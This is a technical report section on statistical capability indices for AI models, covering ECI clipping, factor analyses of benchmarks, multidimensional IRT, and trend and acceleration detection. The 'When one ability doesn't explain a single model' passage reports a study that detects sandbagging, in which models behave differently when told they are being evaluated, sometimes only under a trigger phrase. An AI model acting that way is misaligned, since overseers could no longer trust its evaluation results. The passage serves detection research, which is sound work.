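The shrinking noise is realistic for luck in answering questions, because the score of a model that rarely fails has little room to vary. It is less realistic for wrong answer keys or refusals, which can lower a very capable model's score by several points. The ECI may therefore overstate the precision of scores near 100%.

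### How to record a perfect score

Epoch AI models the errors with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1. It therefore changes any score above 0.999 to 0.999 and any score below 0.001 to 0.001, a step called clipping. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index for depending on this choice.

The difference between the limits matters because, although 0.99 and 0.999 are less than a percentage point apart, their log-odds are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 and ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.9. Dividing the log-odds by a benchmark's slope gives how many ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty the curve reaches that score.

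| Recorded score | Log-odds | Points above difficulty, ARC-AGI | Points above difficulty, WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 14 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 22 | 57 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 33 | 86 |

If a model's estimated ability depended on one perfect score, moving the limit from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the estimate by 11 points for a perfect score on ARC-AGI and 29 for one on WeirdML. In practice, the model's other scores limit this increase. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, but it then keeps all of that model's scores, including the perfect ones.

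The beta distribution gives those scores considerable influence. Take two possible predictions for a model's score, μ₁ and μ₂. The part of the difference between their log-likelihoods that depends on the recorded score y is

φ(μ₁ − μ₂) × ln(y / (1 − y)), where φ = (1 − 4s²) / (4s²)

With s = 0.1, φ is 24. For predictions of 98% and 90%, changing y from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 24 × 0.08 × 2.3, or about 4.4, to the difference. This makes the evidence for the higher prediction about 85 times stronger, even though the model's answers are the same. In a least-squares fit with errors of 10 points, the same change would make the evidence only about 7% stronger, so the problem is largely a side effect of the Bayesian revision.

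The fit can respond by raising the abilities of models with perfect scores, lowering the benchmark's difficulty, or changing its slope or noise level. Only a refit can show how far the published index would move. The same issue arises at the bottom, where a score of zero becomes 0.001, with log-odds of −6.9.

A fixed limit is also hard to justify for benchmarks of different sizes. On a 30-question test, a model that makes one mistake scores 0.967, which is 3.4 in log-odds, while a perfect score is clipped to 0.999, which is 6.9. The last question then adds about as much to the log-odds as the previous 14, which take a model from 15 correct answers to 29. A perfect score on thousands of questions is also clipped to 0.999, although it is much stronger evidence of high ability.

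A beta-binomial distribution would solve both problems for benchmarks that count correct answers. It models the number of correct answers out of the total, so it can handle perfect scores without clipping and accounts for the test's length. Scores from rubrics or partial credit would still need another method. Until the index changes its method, refitting it with several clipping limits would show which rankings depend on the choice of limit.

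## Testing whether one ability explains the scores

A joint scale like the ECI assumes that one ability accounts for most of the differences between models. Evaluators can test this assumption by checking how scores on different benchmarks correlate. If one ability explains all the scores, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on the others, and the remaining differences should look like noise.

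### From correlations to factors

The table shows correlations across 29 language models, as reported in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, while HellaSwag and OpenbookQA mostly test common sense.

| | GSM8K | MATH | HellaSwag | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
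| HellaSwag | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.96 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Here the four weights are nearly equal, and this sum, the first component, accounts for 78% of the total variance. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is roughly the mathematics scores minus the common-sense scores and accounts for another 20%.

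The first component's 78% share measures how high the correlations are on average and is a poor guide to their pattern, so it isn't strong evidence for one ability. When p tests all have the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (p − 1)r)/p. The average correlation in the table is 0.71, and (1 + 3 × 0.71)/4 is also 78%. A table with a correlation of 0.71 for every pair of tests would give the same share as this one, which has two obvious groups.

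Factor analysis does use the pattern. With one factor, it models a score on test i as

xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

where f is the unobserved factor, λᵢ is the test's loading on it, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. If the scores are standardised, two tests should correlate at λᵢλⱼ. To produce 0.96 within both pairs, all four loadings must be about 0.98, but then mathematics and common sense would also correlate at 0.96. One factor therefore can't reproduce the table. Two factors that correlate at 0.6 can, because 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.6 is 0.58, the average correlation between the pairs.

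PCA also has no equivalent of eᵢ. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that PCA therefore treats the quirks of each benchmark, such as its answer format, as part of the models' capabilities.

Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same shape. Researchers also check the fit with statistics such as the CFI, which should be at least 0.90, and the RMSEA, which should be at most 0.10.

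Even a good fit doesn't show what the factors are. An evaluator could describe the four tests equally well with a mathematics ability and a common-sense ability, or with a general ability and a leaning towards mathematics. Researchers choose the version that is easiest to interpret, and they name the factors themselves.

### The first studies

Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance: comprehension (33%), language modelling, or predicting the next word of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as one would expect with so few models. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups.

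The reasoning factor depends heavily on the two strongest versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two scores account for almost 80% of the factor's variance across the 29 models. The factor may therefore partly reflect changes OpenAI made to its training in 2022.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from human ability theory: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

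The four abilities didn't separate as expected. A general factor and a smaller factor combining specialised knowledge with reading and writing fitted the scores better. The average correlation was 0.73, and according to Kearns, the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40–50%. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned expertise.

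In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) aimed to predict results rather than explain them. They applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%.

The 77 models came from 21 families, each with several sizes trained in a similar way. Within a family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained more from the same compute than others. The components also predicted performance on harder tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

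### How size and release date raise the correlations

The link with compute suggests that the scores are highly correlated because developers keep training larger models on more data, which improves almost every score at once.

Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, so their scores don't correlate among models of the same generation. If the variance between generations is four times the variance within them, the scores will correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 across all models. An evaluator who tested only the newest generation would find no correlation.

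Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its collection, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, which nearly any benchmark would rank similarly. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

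Kearns tested how much of the correlation comes from model size, using results from 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts the score from the model's number of parameters, then correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Parameter count therefore accounts for part of the common factor but leaves most of it unexplained. The rest may reflect scale in a wider sense, since parameter count doesn't measure the amount or quality of training data.

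Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for the size of the AI models and disappears when the analysis includes size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In Kearns's analysis, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

However, that version also converts the scores to log-odds. With the conversion but no information about size, the shares were already 41% and 37%, so the conversion, not the size term, broke up the dominant factor. The number of abilities an evaluator finds can therefore depend on the scale of the scores as well as on the models.

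Even a very strong general factor leaves meaningful differences in scores unexplained. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and the factor explains 80% of the variance, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 20, or about 9 points. The joint scale of Ho and colleagues has typical errors of a similar size. An error of 9 points doesn't change the order of GPT-2 and GPT-5, but it can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

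### A pattern by company

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the scores behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives similar positive weights to most benchmarks. If the differences that remain after removing a general factor were only noise, they wouldn't depend on who built the model.

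The second component has high positive weights for benchmarks where an agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights for visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. GPT-5 is among the lowest even though it was one of the strongest models in the data, because this component measures which kinds of task a model is relatively good at, not how good it is overall.

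The statistical evidence for the second component is fairly weak, since it was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models for each, which can exaggerate existing patterns, including similarities between models from one company. But the pattern matches Anthropic's focus on agents that write code.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Anthropic's models provide slight evidence for the contingent world, because the company's work on agents didn't make them exceptional at advanced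 mathematics.

If the deep explanation is right, a model with a high general score should do well on a new kind of task immediately, whereas under the contingent explanation it might not until developers train for it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, but outsiders can't tell what counts as unusual without knowing the training data.

### General and specific abilities together

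Several studies in 2026 fitted statistical models with more than one ability to results on individual items, as Polo and colleagues had done in 2024 to shorten benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures, using more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and samples of items from its six benchmarks. The table gives each structure's RMSEA and its AUC for predicting results left out of the fit, where 0.5 is chance.

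| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

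Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure. A single general ability predicts quite well, but adding an ability for each benchmark improves the predictions. The most flexible structure has the best RMSEA and one of the worst AUCs, which is a sign of overfitting.

In the bifactor version, general ability rose steadily with model size. Of the six benchmark-specific abilities, only the one for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro also rose clearly. The ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, depended on how developers trained the model after pretraining. Models set up for chat instructions scored 1.8 units higher on it but 1.0 unit lower on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, though the MuSR estimate was much less stable. Burnell and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 2023, when training to follow instructions was associated with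 better reasoning and worse next-word prediction.

The benchmark names only partly describe what the items have in common. Flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random. Some pairs of items also stayed correlated under every structure, which violates local independence.

A ranking of models by the general factor had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's own ranking, which uses a plain average. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The two methods therefore give similar orderings of models that are far apart, but different results for which model is best.

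### What individual questions measure

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI, uses multidimensional IRT. With two abilities, a common version of the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Each item has a discrimination for each ability, a₁ and a₂, so the fit can show which ability an item depends on. The item's overall difficulty is set by d. Ai2 used results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Without including any information about each benchmark's purpose in the fit, Ai2 found two main abilities, which it interprets as safety and general reasoning. Repeated fits gave the same two.

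The choice of benchmarks made that result likely, because six of them test reasoning and the other ten come from a safety suite. The findings about individual benchmarks are more informative. Scores on BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. Its questions require keeping track of who did what, so a low score may partly reflect confusion rather than bias. This is consistent with Burnell and colleagues' data, in which BBQ and GSM8K scores had a correlation of 0.97.

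WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In Ai2's suite, a model earns credit for not giving the answer, so models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower. Two other benchmarks mixed different kinds of items. In WildJailbreak, scores depended more on safety for harmful prompts and more on reasoning for harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text had much less to do with safety than scores on its other questions did.

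The BenchMIRT formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared this with a product, in which a task requires both abilities:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

Suppose a model has abilities of 3 and −2, a₁ = a₂ = 1, and all difficulties and d are 0. The first formula gives it a 73% chance of success, while the product gives 11%.

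Eleven fairly small models attempted 1,040 planning problems under up to three conditions. The product formula with two abilities had the best BIC and predicted 86.1% of held-out results correctly, compared with 84.7% for one ability. Adding a second ability to the sum formula brought no improvement. Of the two abilities in the product formula, working out what a single action does improved with model size and longer reasoning, while working out which goals can be reached hardly changed.

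That last result weakens the case for a second ability. If θ₂ is nearly the same for every model, the second part of the product is a fixed ceiling for each item, like d in the 4PL. One ability and some items with low ceilings could then explain much of the data.

### Four abilities from a nearly empty table

The case for several abilities is stronger when people take the same tests as the models. Most people score nearly perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models do the opposite. If a single scale of ability explained the scores, the same test would be harder for both groups.

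A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore estimates four abilities for each test taker, corresponding to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks, and older question-answering benchmarks. The test takers include groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The extension predicts left-out scores much better than a one-ability version.

The data barely support estimating four abilities. Only 6% of the pairings of test taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test taker has about six scores from which to estimate all four. Repeated runs of the fit found different sets of axes, and settled on one set only after the developers added two priors. The first requires, for example, that experts be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis. The second assumes that each new release in a model family is likely to improve on the previous one.

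The runs still split into two solutions. Six of ten agreed on where to place the groups of people, and the other four put them an average of 2.7 units lower on the agent axis. The two solutions described the scores equally well. The axis for older benchmarks also depends on which models were tested, because developers stopped running many of these benchmarks around mid-2024. This axis may partly separate generations of models rather than kinds of ability.

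### Safety scores

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of their eight safety benchmarks, then applied factor analysis to the 134 of their 192 models that had a valid result on every item. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
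| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

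One ability could still explain this opposition, because reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes the correlations positive, and one factor can then describe all three benchmarks. But the opposition makes the benchmarks' average misleading, because a gain on one cancels a loss on another. The evidence for a second ability is the near-zero correlation (0.01) between truthfulness and refusal strictness.

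The third factor is less certain, because some criteria favoured three factors and others two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The third factor is defined mainly by AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks in the suite that are scored by searching the answers for fixed phrases. Some of the correlation between them may therefore come from the scoring method rather than from how models handle harm.

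### Why capability and safety scores differ

A capability benchmark is scored on correct answers, and getting one question right rarely makes a model worse at another, so more compute and better data tend to raise all the scores. Safety benchmarks also depend on a choice about how cautious a model should be.

Suppose a model rates how harmful each request seems and refuses those it rates above a threshold. Suppose also that the ratings of harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions whose averages are two standard deviations apart.

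| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 98% |
| Middle | 84% | 84% |
| Strict | 98% | 50% |

The two scores move in opposite directions if models differ only in their threshold, but rise together if models differ in how well they tell the requests apart. For example, both scores are 93% when the averages are three standard deviations apart and the threshold is midway between them. The negative correlations in the safety study suggest that differences in threshold affected these models' scores more than differences in how well they told the requests apart. A sample with more very weak models, or one from developers with similar policies, could give a different result.

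The choice of benchmarks matters as much. A safety suite with only HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB would seem to measure one thing. Scoring WMDP for correct answers instead of withheld ones would make it another test of general capability. Capability scores look less uniform when the sample includes people, or models trained for different purposes. A share of variance therefore describes a particular set of models and benchmarks, and evaluators should recalculate it for the models they want to compare.

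### When one ability doesn't explain a single model

A scale that fits most models can still fit one of them poorly. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a test taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones shows poor fit, even if its total score is ordinary.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for sandbagging, or deliberately behaving differently during an evaluation. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then checked their answers on HarmBench. At a threshold that would falsely flag 10% of ordinary models, person-fit detected 90% of cases where the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of cases where a particular phrase triggered the caution.

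When a model was extra cautious on every item, person-fit detected only 35% of cases, because the answers looked like those of a stricter model. Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one detected 84% of these cases. The models in the experiment were following an instruction to behave differently, and a model trained to hide the change could be harder to detect.

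## Reading progress over time from a joint scale

Because a joint scale such as the ECI spans generations of benchmarks, evaluators can plot models' estimated abilities against their release dates and measure how fast ability has risen. This growth rate depends on the distances between models' abilities, which are harder to estimate than the models' ranking.

### The pace at the frontier

Ho and colleagues measured the pace of progress on their original scale using only frontier models, those with the highest estimated ability when released. Ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so at that pace their developers were a few months apart.

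If the line continued, the best models would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Slower growth in computing power could make the line less steep, and AI systems that speed up AI research could make it steeper. Ho and colleagues made the same kind of forecast as of September 2024, and the next year's models were slightly better than it predicted. Every model that set a new record that year was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

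### How much comes from better algorithms

Ability can rise because developers use more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) or because better methods get more out of the same compute. Ho and colleagues separate the two with the formula

C = k ln F + b

where C is ability, F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of ability. They then worked out b for the frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.

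When b rises by 0.297, a developer can reach the same ability with ln F lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Since e^1.77 is 5.9, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate depends heavily on which family k is estimated from.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
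| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The formula divides by k inside an exponent, so a modest change in k has a large effect. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. The formula also assumes that k is the same at every scale of compute, which they didn't have enough data to test.

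### Detecting an acceleration

If AI systems began to do much of the work of AI research, their ability might rise faster. Ho and colleagues built a detector for such a change. It fits two straight lines to the frontier, joined at the best-fitting breakpoint, and flags an acceleration if the second slope is more than twice the first.

Ho and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data. With moderate noise, and with every model following the faster trend, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of the simulations with steady progress, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At that average rate, if one period in ten contained a real doubling and the detector found every one, it would raise an alarm in 44% of periods, and fewer than a quarter of those alarms would be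 real. Ho and colleagues recommend it only for flagging changes that deserve a closer look.

On the real data, the best breakpoint was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below the detector's alarm threshold. The breakpoint falls about five months before the first reasoning models. But with few frontier models on either side, the date is imprecise, and reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration.

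### The ECI in 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and were 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. In an earlier analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI separated reasoning models from non-reasoning models instead of searching for a breakpoint. The frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models also starts 4.7 points higher in September 2024, which is equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

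| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Trend for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

The last score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The last trend value is an extrapolation, because Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, with 169. Claude Fable 5.2 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and is at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval (164 to 174). This comparison is slightly inexact because Epoch AI has since switched to its Bayesian method, which moved the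 scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. The preceding summer, taken alone, would have suggested a slowdown. No model released after Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June beat its score in the September data, while the trend line climbed to 165 by the end of August.

The Bayesian method also estimates how certain the ranking is. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

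### Converting ability into working time

Few people have a feel for 0.55 units of ability, so Ho and colleagues converted their scale into METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had tested, and kept the rest to check it:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, C is 2.65. Multiplying by 3.69 gives 9.78, subtracting 4.58 leaves 5.20, and e^5.20 is 181 minutes. METR's estimates were 138 minutes with its original tasks and 214 with the revised ones.

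The fit has an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough models in common with METR's data. One of them, FrontierMath, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

Because the horizon grows exponentially with ability, small errors in ability become large errors in the horizon. A difference of 0.1 units changes the horizon by 45%, so the ten strongest models, all within 0.2 units, could differ in horizon by a factor of two. A gain of 0.55 units over a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. This is close to the doubling times that METR has measured directly since 2023.

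### How developers use such scales

Google DeepMind funded the original study, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. The most detailed public use by a developer is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card introduced Anthropic's own version, the Anthropic ECI or AECI.

The AECI combines Epoch AI's public data with Anthropic's own results. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results with the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with the public ECI.

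Anthropic uses the scale to look for signs that the pace of AI progress has doubled, which is relevant to one of its risk thresholds. It takes the best configuration of each of its record-setting models, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the breakpoint. The error bars on the model's score are wide because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable set could raise or lower the score.

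Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace:

- The staff responsible for the main advances said they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope leading up to a model reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show what the new model will contribute.
- Staff reported that the new model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress would less than double.
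- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

Anthropic calls the first reason its most direct evidence, but it is also the one outsiders are least able to check, because the research details are confidential.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds two explanations that don't involve AI doing research. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up. It may also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, a step it couldn't keep repeating at the same rate.

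In the next system card, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the earlier trend of 13.6 AECI points a year, while Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was the weaker of the two models, so its score can't show whether the frontier kept accelerating. The lead also depends on the subject. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on an index that Epoch AI built from cybersecurity benchmarks alone.

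Outsiders can also use the AECI to predict results that METR hasn't published. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the scores off Anthropic's chart and fitted them to METR's horizons, with an R² above 0.99. The fit gives a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's longest task at the time took people 30 hours, so its suite couldn't confirm the second figure. The 80% horizons, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, are easier to check. Successive models from one company tend to improve on both measures at once, so the high R² is less impressive than it looks.

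By November 2026, the dispute had moved from the size of the acceleration to its cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest system card, cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore objects to Anthropic's decision that the new models don't cross one of its thresholds for AI autonomy. The AECI can't identify the cause of the acceleration, because its slope would steepen in the same way whether progress came from research by AI, human ideas or more computing power.

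### The same order with different distances

The main objection to all these growth rates is that benchmark scores determine the order of models much better than the distances between them. Suppose an evaluator replaces every ability C with E = e^C and every benchmark difficulty D with G = e^D. The formula for a benchmark score, σ(α(C − D)), then becomes

score = E^α / (E^α + G^α)

The predicted scores and the ranking are unchanged. But a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in C becomes growth of 73% a year in E, with larger absolute gains every year. Scores alone can't show which version is right, so they can't show whether progress is steady or accelerating in any absolute sense.

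Evaluators usually prefer C because equal gains in C multiply the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor. This convention is sensible, but it depends on the S-shaped curve, and the cut-off straight line that Ho and colleagues tried predicted scores about as well.

A sudden break is less vulnerable to this objection than a gradual acceleration. The frontier had the same ability just before and just after April 2024, so a smooth change of scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor at that point and leaves their ratio at 1.95. However, a scale whose units change abruptly can also create an apparent break. If units above an ability of 1.8 represented half as much real improvement as those below, steady progress would seem to double in speed as the frontier passed 1.8.

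*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much distances on a joint scale can matter in practice. It estimates how fast the price of AI falls when ability is held constant. The study fits a joint scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, then uses regression to relate each model's posted price to its ability and the month. The month effects show how prices change at a fixed ability.

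Ten benchmarks connect the older models on this scale to the newer ones. On six of them, models with the same estimated ability scored differently depending on their year of release. Leaked questions could cause this, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu refitted the scale without the six benchmarks and compared the two versions on 496 models that had a known price and appeared on both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.998, but the price trend was slower on the refitted scale.

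| How the regression treats uncertainty in ability | Yearly fall in log price, all ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the best estimates as if they were exact | 0.89 (a 59% fall) | 0.38 (32%) |
| Pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for their release period | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Repeats the analysis with many plausible abilities | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |

Dropping the six benchmarks slows the fall by 0.51 a year in the first row (95% interval 0.30 to 0.74) and by 0.40 in the second (0.23 to 0.59). The third row uses the method Zhu had chosen in advance. The estimated change there is 0.17, but its interval, −0.32 to 0.67, is too wide to establish that the fall slows.

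The slowdown comes from a change in the estimated relationship between ability and cost. With all ten benchmarks and the best estimates, a model one standard deviation more able than another typically cost 2.7 times as much. Without the six, it cost 1.6 times as much. The regression therefore adjusted much less for the new models' higher ability, even though their ranks had hardly changed.

The result is strong evidence that a ranking can stay stable while the distances within it change, but weaker evidence against growth rates in ability. Over the 18 months of the study, the average ability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations on the full scale and by 1.55 without the six benchmarks. The changes in spacing changed the link between ability and price much more than they changed the overall gain.

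### Support from other measures

One reply to the objection is that Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and found that the growth rate doesn't depend heavily on any particular one. A few odd benchmarks are therefore unlikely to have produced the trend, but every refit used the same S-shaped curve, so the check can't show that the curve is right.

Time horizons provide a more independent test because they don't depend on other models' scores. If the joint scale were badly stretched in one region, its relationship with the logarithm of the horizon would curve there, but a straight line fits fairly well. However, both measures rise with release date, which would produce a high correlation even if their spacing differed somewhat. Using the logarithm is also a choice, so although the agreement shows that a step on one scale matches a similar step on the other, it doesn't show that each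 step is an equal improvement in underlying ability.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics questions, and an index of WeirdML's machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curve shapes to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. To compare the curves, they fitted each one to the earlier AI models, tested its predictions for the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the test.

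The first three measures all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the data don't determine the exact growth rate or whether the change was sudden.

The agreement is meaningful because the three measures calculate distances in different ways. The ECI uses average benchmark scores, the mathematics index uses results on individual questions, and METR uses the time humans take to complete tasks. The measures aren't fully independent, since they cover many of the same models, and the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks.

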